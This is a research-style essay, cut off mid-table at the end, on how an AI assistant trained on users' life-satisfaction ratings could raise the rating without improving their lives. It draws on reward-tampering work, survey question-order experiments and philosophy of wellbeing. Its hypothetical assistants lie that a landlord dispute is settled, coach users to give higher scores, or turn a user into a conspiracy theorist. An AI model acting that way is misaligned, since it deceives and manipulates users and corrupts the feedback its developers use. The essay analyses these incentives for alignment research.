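# Separating influence on the wellbeing report from influence on wellbeing itself

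## What is a wellbeing report, and how can an AI system affect it?

A wellbeing report is a person's own rating of how well their life is going, or of how satisfied they are with some part of it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes an AI personal assistant that learns from ratings like these. It regularly asks its user how satisfied they are with it and adjusts its behaviour to raise the rating. It might do this by becoming more useful, but it might also learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

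That second outcome could come about in two ways, on their account. The user could drift into a habit of giving high ratings, or could come to want simpler things, which the assistant can supply more easily. A user who has only got used to answering "nine" is no better off, while one who wants less may really be more content, though it is harder to say whether their life has improved. The assistant's score goes up in either case, as it would if the assistant got better at its job.

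*Wellbeing* means how well a person's life goes for that person (theories differ on what this consists in). The *report* is the user's own rating of their wellbeing or satisfaction, which a developer uses as a measurement. The *reporting process* is everything that turns a person's wellbeing into an answer, such as how they read the question, what they take a 7 to mean, and whether they want to please whoever is asking. A report can rise because the person's wellbeing improved or because the reporting process changed, just as a thermometer's reading can rise because someone heated the room or because someone held a match under the bulb.

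### Why train on the user's own rating?

The usual wellbeing question comes from official statistics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025) recommends that national surveys ask people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). By the OECD's count, close to 90% of its member states collect data on life satisfaction. The question is meant to elicit a considered judgment about one's life, and interviewers are not supposed to treat the answer as a measure of current mood.

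The OECD's instructions for using the question show how easily the reporting process can change. The OECD tells survey designers to put the question near the start, straight after the demographic items, and never just after questions that may stir strong emotions or make people think about their health or household finances. People's health and finances don't change between one survey question and the next, so this advice makes sense only if the same person may give a different number depending on what came just before. The OECD also warns that some respondents pick the top of the scale for every item because they are bored or have not understood.

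A statistical office can deal with much of this by asking everyone the same questions in the same order, so that the order affects everyone's answers in roughly the same way. But an AI assistant may have talked with its user every day for a month before the question comes up, and what it said may differ from user to user.

Developers would want a wellbeing rating mostly because the signals that are easier to get are worse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot with users' "Love" reactions to its messages as a primary reward signal. A model was used to predict these reactions, and over ten past updates to the chatbot, the predicted rate of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. But the paper cautions that without separate checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy, this score would give too much weight to a positive tone.

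When people bring an assistant their relationships and hard decisions, their approval in the moment can be a poor guide to their wellbeing. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may win the user's approval each time, but repeated over weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation. The paper proposes that developers ask consenting users again days or weeks later, and use the answers first to evaluate a system and then, once researchers have validated the measures, to train it. It suggests several instruments for evaluation, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, an established questionnaire.

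Some experimental evidence supports waiting. In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated an AI system, learned how things had turned out, and then rated it again. Satisfaction dropped significantly for a model trained on immediate ratings, while a model trained on simulated hindsight ratings did better on the second rating.

Waiting to ask users about their wellbeing helps when time shows that an earlier answer was wrong. It helps much less if the assistant has spent those weeks teaching the user to rate generously, because the later answer comes from the same reporting process. Anderson and colleagues accept that this measurement is difficult and want training to place explicit limits on manipulation, but their proposal still needs a way to distinguish an improvement in the user's life from a more favorable report.

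Developers have begun to take an interest in their users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 users of its Claude models related to their use of AI, and found that how people approached AI tended to matter more than how much they used it. Studying users in this way is very different from rewarding a model based on their answers.

A mental health trial reported in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It followed 1,121 adults in the United States through a 60-day programme of text messages. Every participant received a daily request to rate their mood from 1 to 9. In one group, a learning algorithm chose the type of mental health tip and the time of day to send it, aiming to raise the mood rating requested three hours later. A second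 group got tips at random, and a third got no tips. Depression scores on a separate questionnaire fell by 25% over the whole sample, and anxiety scores by 24%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). In an exploratory analysis, the algorithm did better than random tips on depression scores among people whose depression was mild at the start.

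This tells us little about manipulation, because the algorithm could only choose among six categories of tip or send nothing, and people had written all the tips in advance. A chat assistant writes its own sentences, some of which could be about the rating. Even in the trial, the mood rating was ambiguous. One tip asked participants to think of three things they were thankful for. If that raised the rating three hours later, the person's day might have improved, or the tip might only have changed how they judged it. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues also suggest that a daily question about mood may itself do people good, but they could not check this because every group was asked the question.

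### A graph of causes

It helps to draw the situation as a graph with six variables: the system's action, the user's living conditions, the user's beliefs, the user's wellbeing, the reporting process and the report. An *arrow* from one variable to another means that the first can directly affect the second. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so that one can travel along it from cause to effect. Three directed paths lead from the action to the report:

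- action → living conditions → wellbeing → report
- action → beliefs → wellbeing → report
- action → reporting process → report

Only the last of these paths bypasses wellbeing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that one variable can affect another only if a directed path runs from the first to the second, and that even then the effect could be zero. So the graph alone shows only that an assistant might be able to raise the report through the reporting process. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given assistant can, and by how much.

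An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally have determined it, and lets the variables that depend on it respond. This differs from observing the value the variable takes without intervention. Suppose users whose housing disputes have ended report higher satisfaction than users whose disputes continue. Some of the difference may come from the settlements, and some may arise because people with reasonable landlords both settle sooner and live more pleasantly. Isolating the effect of settling requires comparing the report a user gives when the assistant settles their dispute with the report the same user would have given if it had not.

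The last term is the *reward function*, the rule that turns what a system's designers can observe into the number that training pushes the system to maximise. In the simplest design the reward is just the report. The paper on reward tampering separates the reward that would encourage the intended task from the reward that the system in fact receives, and here the gap between them is easy to write down. For an action *a*, let *L(a)*, *B(a)* and *P(a)* stand for the living conditions, beliefs and reporting process that result from it. Let *w* be the rule by which living conditions and beliefs make up wellbeing, and *r* the rule by which wellbeing and the reporting process produce an answer. Then:

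report(*a*) = *r*( *w*( *L(a)*, *B(a)* ), *P(a)* )

The developer wants the system to choose the action with the highest *w*, but the reward makes it choose the action with the highest *r*. The two choices agree if every available action leaves the reporting process *P* the same and higher wellbeing always produces a higher answer. If some action can change *P*, the two choices can differ.

Graphs of this shape also fit other systems, and researchers call them causal influence diagrams when they mark a decision and a goal. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses one for a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user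 more predictable. Both routes affect the same click count, just as all three routes above affect the same report.

### The dispute with the landlord

For example, a user might be in a dispute with a landlord over repairs and a withheld deposit. The dispute has made their flat unpleasant and their evenings worse. Their AI assistant can write letters, look up the law and talk with them, and at the end of the month it will ask them the standard life-satisfaction question. Here are four things the assistant might do.

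It can settle the dispute. The landlord makes the repairs and returns part of the deposit, and the user learns of it.

The AI system can falsely say the dispute is settled. The flat is unchanged, but for now the user believes the repairs are booked and the money is on its way.

An AI system can coach the user to give a higher score. It might say that most people in a similar position answer 8, or that scores below 7 are for people in real trouble. This changes how the user uses the scale, but not their flat or their view of the dispute.

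An assistant can also correct a groundless fear. For example, if a user has been lying awake worrying about an eviction that their lease plainly rules out, the assistant can show them the clause.

The table shows how many points each action adds to the user's report on the 0 to 10 scale, compared with the user's answer if the assistant had done nothing. The figures are invented. One can read them as averages over many such users, since a single person answers in whole numbers. In this example, the effects along different paths add up, though real effects may not.

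| Action | Through living conditions | Through beliefs | Through the reporting process | Total added to the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Falsely say it is settled | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Coach the user to answer higher | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct a groundless fear | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A false settlement adds three times as much through beliefs as a real one, at least until the user finds out it is false. A real settlement is a compromise, and the user knows what they gave up, whereas for a false one the assistant can make up terms that are as generous as it chooses.

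A system that maximises the report will coach the user, because coaching adds 1.5 points, settling adds 1.0, and the reward function contains only the reported score. The system doesn't have to dislike the user or have any notion of cheating to do this.

People also respond to such incentives, and some institutions already have rules about this. The Office for Students' *National Student Survey* collects students' opinions of their universities in the United Kingdom, and prospective students use the results. The regulator holds that anyone using the data needs to know that no university has pushed its students to misrepresent their opinions. Ipsos, the polling company, gives universities a guide to encouraging students to respond without inappropriately influencing their answers.

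If the developer finds a way to give the assistant no credit for coaching, the best remaining action is the lie, at 1.2 points. If the developer also withholds credit for any effect that works through the user's beliefs, the lie scores nothing and settling the dispute scores highest, at 0.6. But correcting the fear also scores nothing, so the assistant has no reason to show the user the clause that would let them sleep. It also gains nothing by telling the user that the dispute is over.

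The lie and the correction follow exactly the same arrows in the graph, so we cannot use the graph to settle this. They differ because the lie creates a false belief and the correction a true one, and whether that matters to wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. Coaching raises a more technical problem. Nearly everyone would agree that it deserves no credit, but the developer sees only the final number, and a 7 from coaching looks like any other 7. Can a developer reward an assistant for settling the dispute without also rewarding it for coaching the answer? And how much reward should the developer give for the comforting lie and for the true reassurance?

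## Can a life-satisfaction report change while wellbeing stays the same?

The 1.5 points that coaching added in the landlord example are invented, but survey researchers have measured a similar effect by testing how much people's answers change when only the survey changes.

Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, studied a poll that became a large experiment almost by accident. From January 2008, the American polling company Gallup telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen adults every day and asked them to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Deaton wanted to know how the financial crisis had affected these answers, but the biggest jump in three years came on 6 April 2009, when nothing much happened. A real gain of that size would have required income per head to more than double.

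The questionnaire did change that day. Throughout 2008 interviewers had opened with political questions (how people would vote, whether they approved of the president) and then gone straight to the ladder. In early January 2009 Gallup began asking a random half of its sample the political questions first and the other half none. Those asked about politics placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. On 6 April Gallup inserted a question between the politics and the ladder: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The gap shrank to less than 0.1. In August Gallup cut the political questions to one, about President Obama's performance, and the gap vanished.

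For comparison, unemployed people in the same poll stood about 0.8 of a rung below people in full-time work, after adjusting for income, age, marital status and other factors. At that rate, three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average as much as the political questions did. Deaton thinks the gap probably overstates the harm of losing a job, since poor health can cause both unemployment and unhappiness. He also calculated that a rise of five percentage points in unemployment, together with a 5% fall in income, should lower the average by only 0.06 of a rung.

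Because Gallup assigned the questionnaires at random, the two halves had on average the same jobs, marriages and health, and being asked about the president didn't change those circumstances. In the notation of the landlord example, living conditions *L* were the same in both halves, so the difference must come from the reporting process *P*, unless the questions affected people's wellbeing in the minute or so before they answered. The experiment doesn't show which half's answers were more accurate. Deaton treats the answers from the half without political questions as undistorted, which seems reasonable, but randomisation only establishes that at least one set of answers is distorted.

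### Did the political questions make people feel worse?

Perhaps talking about politics put people in a bad mood, and their ladder scores reflected a real but short-lived change. Later in the interview, Gallup also asked whether people had felt a lot of stress, worry, anger or happiness the day before. The table uses Deaton's figures to compare the effect of the political questions with the gap between unemployed people and full-time employees.

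| Answer | Effect of hearing political questions first | Unemployed people compared with full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, 0 to 10 | about −0.6 | about −0.8 |
| A lot of worry yesterday | +0.6 percentage points | +17.9 percentage points |
| A lot of stress yesterday | +1.7 percentage points | +5.2 percentage points |
| A lot of anger yesterday | +0.6 percentage points | +5.7 percentage points |
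| A lot of happiness yesterday | no significant difference | −4.7 percentage points |

The political questions lowered ladder scores by three quarters as much as unemployment did, but their effect on worry was only about a thirtieth as large as unemployment's. If the questions had really made people's lives feel as bad as the ladder scores suggest, one would expect people to have reported more worry and less happiness than they did.

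This test is imperfect. The interview could not have changed how anyone felt the day before, so a bad mood could affect these answers only by changing how people remembered that day. The questions also came late, when the mood might have passed. But Deaton has other evidence, which I find more persuasive than the table alone.

Average feelings in the poll were clearly better at weekends than on weekdays, but the average ladder score hardly moved over the week. It would be odd if a few seconds of irritation at politicians changed the ladder score when a whole weekend of better feelings hardly does. Even for people who were irritated, such brief annoyance makes almost no difference to how well their lives are going.

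A likelier explanation is that the questions changed what people had in mind when they judged their lives. In *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, Deaton and Stone (2016) found that a question about the direction of the United States lowered people's evaluations of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. Their view of the country seems to have carried over into how they rated their lives.

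The wording of some happiness questions can lead people to rate the state of the world instead of their own lives, even when no political questions come first. One common question begins "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days". Husser and Fernandez concluded from five representative survey experiments, in *We Are Happier than We Realize*, that answers to it are far more likely to reflect satisfaction with the state of the world than with one's own life.

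There is also some direct evidence of what people think about as they answer. In *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures*, researchers asked people how long they expected to live, sometimes just after asking about their parents' deaths. Those asked about their parents first said they had considered their parents more. Although the order of the questions did not affect how long anyone would live, respondents whose parents had died gave significantly lower estimates when the questions about parents came first. Those whose parents were alive did not.

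### Do other surveys find the same thing?

Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues repeated the political-question experiment with 4,500 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found the effect again. They also tried three ways to remove it, by adding neutral questions or a text that redirected attention, but only one reduced it. So Gallup's success with its single extra question may not carry over to other surveys.

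In Myanmar, asking other questions first raised reported happiness. *How happy are you?* describes a large telephone survey that randomly placed its happiness questions at the start or the end. People who got them at the end were 7 percentage points more likely to report being happy. This case is less clear than Gallup's, because a long conversation with an interviewer might really cheer someone up, particularly in a country in crisis. But the result does mean that researchers can't correct for question order by adding a fixed amount.

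How a survey reaches people also seems to affect the wellbeing they report. *Happy talk* (Dolan and Kavetsos, 2016) compared telephone and face-to-face answers in the United Kingdom's Annual Population Survey from April 2011 to March 2012 and found consistently higher reported wellbeing over the phone. *Comparability of web and telephone survey modes* (Sarracino, Riillo and Mikucka, 2017) found that people in Luxembourg who answered online were more likely to report low wellbeing than those who answered by telephone. Both studies compared existing groups of respondents, and the second used statistical matching to make the groups more alike. This is weaker evidence than Gallup's coin toss, because people who answer by phone may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't record.

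Dolan and Kavetsos also found that life circumstances tended to be more strongly related to the answers people gave face to face. If interviewing by phone causes this difference, it makes reports less sensitive to people's lives as well as higher, and subtracting a constant would correct only the higher level.

To correct Gallup's 2008 figures, Gallup and Deaton estimated what people would have said without the political questions, using two later questions about standard of living whose answers closely tracked the ladder. Americans had more than recovered from the crisis by spring 2009 in the uncorrected series, but in Deaton's corrected series they had still not returned to their January 2008 level by the end of 2010. The political questions had also affected the standard-of-living answers, even with about 16 other questions in between. People who had been asked the political questions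 were 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living, so Deaton had to make a second correction. A developer who checks one report against another runs the same risk that whatever distorted the first also distorted the second.

### What if people guess the answer the researcher wants?

Participants in a study may try to work out what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is known as an experimenter demand effect. Similarly, patients in medical trials sometimes report feeling better because they expect a treatment to work. The demand effect is the closest of these effects to the assistant's coaching.

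de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured the effect by causing it on purpose. They changed what participants believed about the researchers' aims, so as to push some towards higher answers and others towards lower ones. If this deliberate push is at least as strong as whatever people pick up on their own, the answer they would give without any pressure lies somewhere between the two. Across 11 classic tasks the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and the three economists concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest. Their evidence is extensive, with seven preregistered experiments and around 19,000 participants.

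Deaton's margins of error imply that answers on the ladder have a standard deviation of roughly 2 rungs, so an effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a rung. That is less than half the effect of the political questions. The 1.5 points for coaching in the landlord example would be about six times as large, so readers should not treat that figure as typical of a hint's effect.

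This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were not about life satisfaction. They covered things like attitudes to risk and to waiting for money, according to a World Bank blog post. The participants also had no continuing relationship with the researchers, whereas the assistant has a month with its user and is rewarded for finding words that work.

### Are life-satisfaction reports stable all the same?

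Some social psychologists go much further and conclude from context effects that people don't really know how satisfied they are with their lives, and put together a judgment from whatever comes to mind when someone asks. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* objects that even if passing cues influence an answer, more stable information can influence it too.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack goes further on the blog Replication Index, calling the evidence for the stronger view weak and selectively cited. He cites his 2005 review with Shigehiro Oishi, which pooled studies of survey context and does not support the claim of extreme sensitivity. Also, when people complete a multi-item life-satisfaction questionnaire twice, a month apart, their two scores correlate above 0.8, which would be very hard to explain if they were making up their answers on the spot.

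The stability is compatible with Gallup's result, because a correlation measures whether the people who scored high the first time also scored high the second time. If everyone's answer fell by 0.6, the correlation would not change. High correlations are reassuring to a researcher who wants to know which of two groups is more satisfied, provided both got the same questionnaire. They are less reassuring to a developer whose system can affect how each user answers, since they come from people whom nobody was trying to influence.

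The political questions may have briefly lowered wellbeing itself, not just the report of it. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) notes that subjective wellbeing is by definition people's own evaluation of their lives. But someone who cares about this kind of wellbeing presumably cares about how people view their lives from day to day, and one sentence about respondents' personal lives was enough to undo most of the change.

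### The reporting function

Economists call the rule that maps a person's inner state to a point on the scale the *reporting function*. This is *r* in the landlord example, and the survey experiments show that its output can change when *P* changes and wellbeing *w* does not. A separate dispute concerns the function's shape when *P* stays fixed, specifically whether the step from 3 to 4 represents the same improvement as the step from 8 to 9.

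Which average is higher can depend on how much wellbeing each step on the scale stands for. Suppose that under one version of an assistant two users both answer 6, and under another version they answer 3 and 8. The averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first version looks better. Now suppose that each step above 6 stands for three times as much wellbeing as each step below it, which changes the distances between the answers but not their order. An 8 is then worth 12, so the second average becomes 7.5 and the second version looks better.

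*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) traces the history of this problem. In 2008 the economist Andrew Oswald warned that a curved reporting function could distort estimates such as how quickly the benefit of extra income diminishes, though his own data suggested that the function was nearly straight. In 2019 Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that some way of stretching the scale can reverse virtually any finding based on wellbeing reports.

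A reply in 2023 by Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik set out when a reversal can happen. For two groups A and B, the difference in average wellbeing is:

average(A) − average(B) = Σₖ *gap*ₖ × (share of A above *k* − share of B above *k*)

*gap*ₖ is the distance between point *k* and the next point up, and the sum runs over every point except the top one. The gaps are always positive, so if A has the larger share above every point, no stretching can put B ahead. In the example with two users, the first version has the larger share above 3, 4 and 5 but the smaller share above 6 and 7, which is why a reversal was possible. Another reply from 2023, by Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, uses the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their inner state is far from the border between two answers, so response times help show where within a category a person's state falls.

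Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how unevenly people space the steps of a life-satisfaction scale. They asked 1,127 people in the United Kingdom and the United States the usual life-satisfaction question, then had each person drag markers for the scale points along a line so that the distances matched how they had used the scale. They scored the spacing from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.17 after corrections, and about 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal.

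Placing markers on a line is demanding, and people may not know how they use a scale. So Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the marker task with other methods, including one of Oswald's, in which people rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give it in actual units. Oswald's method gave about 0.14, and the other methods mostly gave similar figures.

They then re-ran 1,610 regressions from 73 published papers on wellbeing. With unlimited stretching, about 60% of the estimates could change sign. With stretching no greater than the average they had measured, about 25% could. Hardly any of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could change sign under that limit, which is a fairly good outcome for wellbeing research. The relative sizes of the estimates were much less robust. Even mild stretching substantially changed the amount of income that would make up for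 unemployment.

We can be much more confident that Gallup's political questions lowered people's answers than that they lowered them three quarters as much as unemployment did, because the second claim assumes that the rungs are equally far apart. A reward that weighs one user's rise from 3 to 4 against another's rise from 8 to 9 makes the same assumption. It also assumes that a 6 from one user means the same as a 6 from another, which researchers try to check with calibration questions.

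Coaching could still mislead a developer even if the reporting function were perfectly linear. If an assistant teaches every user to add 1.5 points to the score they would have given, the steps between points stay equal, so a test of their spacing would not detect the coaching.

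## Does changing a user's beliefs improve their wellbeing?

In the landlord example, the assistant's lie about a settlement raises the user's wellbeing report by 1.2 points, and its correction of the groundless fear of eviction raises it by 0.9. Both effects come only through what the user believes. In both cases the user worries less and says so sincerely, so the reporting process is working properly. Whether the user is better off depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

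The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory. According to *hedonism*, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to *desire theories*, it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. *Objective-list theories* include goods such as knowledge or friendship, which benefit people beyond giving them pleasure or what they want. Many social scientists favour a fourth view, the *life-satisfaction theory*, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that they judge it satisfying.

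| Theory | The false settlement | The corrected fear |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better off while the belief lasts | Better off |
| Desire theories | The desire for a settlement remains unfulfilled, though a desire for peace of mind may not | Better off, if the user wanted to stop worrying |
| Objective-list theories | Some pleasure, but a false belief about something important | Both pleasure and knowledge |
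| Life-satisfaction theories | Better off if the judgment alone counts, but not if it has to be informed | Better off |

All four favour the correction, but on a desire theory it benefits the user less than one might expect. The user wanted not to be evicted, and the lease already fulfilled that desire, so the correction fulfils only the desire to stop worrying about eviction.

Desire theorists also disagree about the lie. Derek Parfit, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. On what he calls Preference-Hedonism, only what a person can detect by introspection counts, so they only need to believe that nobody is deceiving them. On his Success Theory, all of a person's preferences about their own life count, so a deception makes their life worse even if they never notice it.

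A hedonist needn't approve of the lie either. Nobody will come to repair the flat, and by the time the user notices, they may have stopped trying to get the deposit back. Over a year, the lie could easily cause more misery than relief. The disagreement is about lies that are never discovered, and philosophers have invented cases to test it.

### The experience machine

In the best-known case, introduced in 1974, Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. In his 1989 version, people connect for the rest of their lives and forget having done so. Friendly aliens run the machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Nozick thought connecting would be a mistake because we want to do certain things, not merely experience doing them.

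Most people say they would refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 version, and 71% refused in a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven. This doesn't prove hedonism false, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The better argument against hedonism is that so many people care about living in touch with reality for its own sake, and the best explanation for this is that living that way is good for them.

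People may also refuse the machine for other reasons. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He told some that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real life. He concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real, and he defends that explanation again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

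De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each. Basil Smith also objected that people who unplugged would lose their relationships, a reason to stay that has little to do with familiarity. But Weijers got a similar result by changing Nozick's story in steps, which together lowered refusals from 84% to about 44%. Cutting irrelevant details lowered refusals by 16 percentage points, while asking about a stranger's choice and removing the advantage of staying put lowered them by 12 points each.

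Hedonists can also reply, without relying on surveys, that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a friendship while checking how much they are enjoying it. If so, we would expect people to value real achievements and real friends for their own sake even if only pleasure were good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the hedonist's strongest response. This reply explains why we would have the intuition against the experience machine whether or not the intuition is true, so it weakens Nozick's argument without establishing hedonism.

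The machine differs from the false settlement in that Nozick's readers know what they are choosing. The assistant's user never gets to choose.

### The deceived businessman

Shelly Kagan's case is closer to the assistant's lie. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) discusses a version in which a man dies believing that his family loved him, his community respected him and his business was thriving. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours wanted his donations. His business partner had embezzled so much that the company was about to fail. Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, asks what sort of facts directly make a person well off, and a hedonist has to exclude facts like these.

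When people compare the deceived businessman with a man whose life was equally pleasant but free of deception, they usually prefer the second life. Weijers argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* that structural problems with the thought experiment make it unreliable evidence about wellbeing. Petersen, drawing on Fred Feldman, suggests that we can't quite believe the deception is complete. We expect the businessman to find out, and our judgment may reflect how miserable that would make him. Petersen adds that people might judge the case differently if the businessman had preferred not to know.

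Some researchers have asked what ordinary people would call someone in this position. Dan Haybron, who summarised several years of informal surveys in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, told participants about a man who thinks his life is going well while everything in it is going catastrophically. They said he was happy but did not have wellbeing, according to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, a blog post about the study. A later series of studies, reported in *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024), gives hedonism more support. People's use of every term tested, including the wellbeing terms, depended far more on the state of mind of the person described than on that person's circumstances.

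The wording of the question matters. If the assistant asks a deceived user "Are you happy?", an honest "yes" may be correct in the ordinary sense of "happy". The developer would then have measured happiness accurately but still not know whether the user's life was going well.

### When the judgment is part of the wellbeing

The life-satisfaction theory causes a different problem, because it makes the user's judgment part of what the developer is trying to measure. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) explains that the theory differs from the three standard theories, none of which centres on a person's reasoned judgment of their life. Hedonism, for example, centres on feelings, and desire theories centre on desires.

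The simplest life-satisfaction theory implies that repairs to the flat improve wellbeing only if they lead the user to judge their life more favourably. When coaching the user, the assistant says that most people in a similar position answer 8. One user might raise their answer to fit in, without changing their mind about their life. Another might conclude that they are doing better than they had thought. A hedonist would count both as changes in the reporting process, unless the second user also felt better. On a life-satisfaction theory, the second user is better off, so some of the 1.5 points for coaching would belong under wellbeing.

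A life-satisfaction theorist can exclude brief shifts, like the one in the Gallup experiment, by counting only settled judgments. But an assistant that talks with someone every day could change their settled judgments too.

Wayne Sumner tries to exclude such changes by identifying wellbeing with *authentic happiness*, which requires a person's satisfaction with their life to be both informed and autonomous. For Sumner, a person is informed enough when no further information would change their assessment. If the businessman learned the truth, Sumner would leave it to him to decide whether his life had been a farce or had been great anyway.

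This gives a workable test for the two actions. A user who discovers that the landlord has agreed to nothing will probably decide they were wrong to be satisfied with the settlement, but a user who has read the lease has nothing like that to discover.

The autonomy requirement covers people who are informed but have learned to expect too little. Sumner's examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife. He suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. An assistant that gradually teaches its user to want less could have a similar effect without saying anything false.

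### Objections to requiring true beliefs

Petersen reads Sumner as saying that experiences based on false beliefs do not count towards wellbeing, and gives a case in which this seems wrong. A stranger points a toy gun at you, which you believe is real, counts to ten, and walks away. On this reading, your terror was not bad for you, because it rested on a false belief.

The same reasoning applies to the user's false fear of eviction. If misery caused by a false belief doesn't count, the assistant removes nothing bad by showing the user the lease. A developer who wants to reward the correction has to count suffering from a false belief as a harm while refusing to count relief from a false belief as a benefit. The developer can defend treating them differently, but needs a reason beyond the rule that beliefs must be true.

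Petersen also asks which of a person's informed judgments should count if they change their mind. Someone may look back on a happy delusion and decide it was worthless, then decide ten years later that it was good for them. Sumner doesn't explicitly say which assessment has authority. A developer who plans to ask users again later would have to decide which answer to count.

Another of Petersen's cases suggests that happiness based on a false belief should be given some weight. You have time to visit one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be very happy, but only because he would wrongly believe that you liked him. The second knows that you dislike him and would enjoy the visit a little. If only authentic happiness counts towards wellbeing and only wellbeing matters morally, you should ignore the first man's happiness altogether, which Petersen finds implausible.

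In the landlord example, a developer could multiply gains from false beliefs by some weight *d* between 0 and 1. The lie would then score 1.2 × *d* and the real settlement would still score 1.0, so the settlement scores higher whenever *d* is below about 0.83. The developer would only have to decide whether deceived happiness is worth clearly less than informed happiness, not whether it is worthless. But the assistant can invent better terms, and a weight that rules out the first lie may not be low enough to rule out a more generous one. If the new lie added 3 points, *d* would have to be below 0.33.

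### Why is cognitive therapy different?

Cognitive therapy also aims to make people feel better by changing what they believe, and few would call it deception. If a patient thinks all their colleagues despise them, the therapist may ask what evidence they have and suggest ways to check. The patient knows the therapist is trying to change their thinking and has usually asked for it. If the method works as intended, the new belief is more accurate than the old one, so it would pass Sumner's test.

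Randomised trials have generally found that cognitive therapy reduces symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with no treatment. But they mostly measure symptoms with questionnaires, and patients know whether they are having therapy, so some of the improvement could be in how patients answer rather than how they feel. Therapy can also change what a patient values, which makes it harder to say whether to judge the result by the patient's values before therapy or after it.

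### Which version of the user should judge?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a person in this situation. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who asked for help might be horrified by the result.

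To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues change the standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, which contains sets of states and actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. They add a set of *cognitive states*, written θ, which include anything in a person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action *a* that takes the world from state *s* to state *s′* becomes *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the action may change θ as well as *s*. Two cognitive states can assign different rewards to the same event, and nothing in the model determines which reward counts.

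Their main example is Bob, who in his natural state values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows him one, he becomes a believer. He then values more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over *H* steps, the two strategies add up as follows, when Bob evaluates each step at the time:

- always show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 × (*H* − 1)
- always leave Bob alone: 10 × *H*

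Over two steps, leaving Bob alone gives a total of 20, compared with 0 for making him a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and the gap keeps growing after that. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations at each step will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead.

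| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
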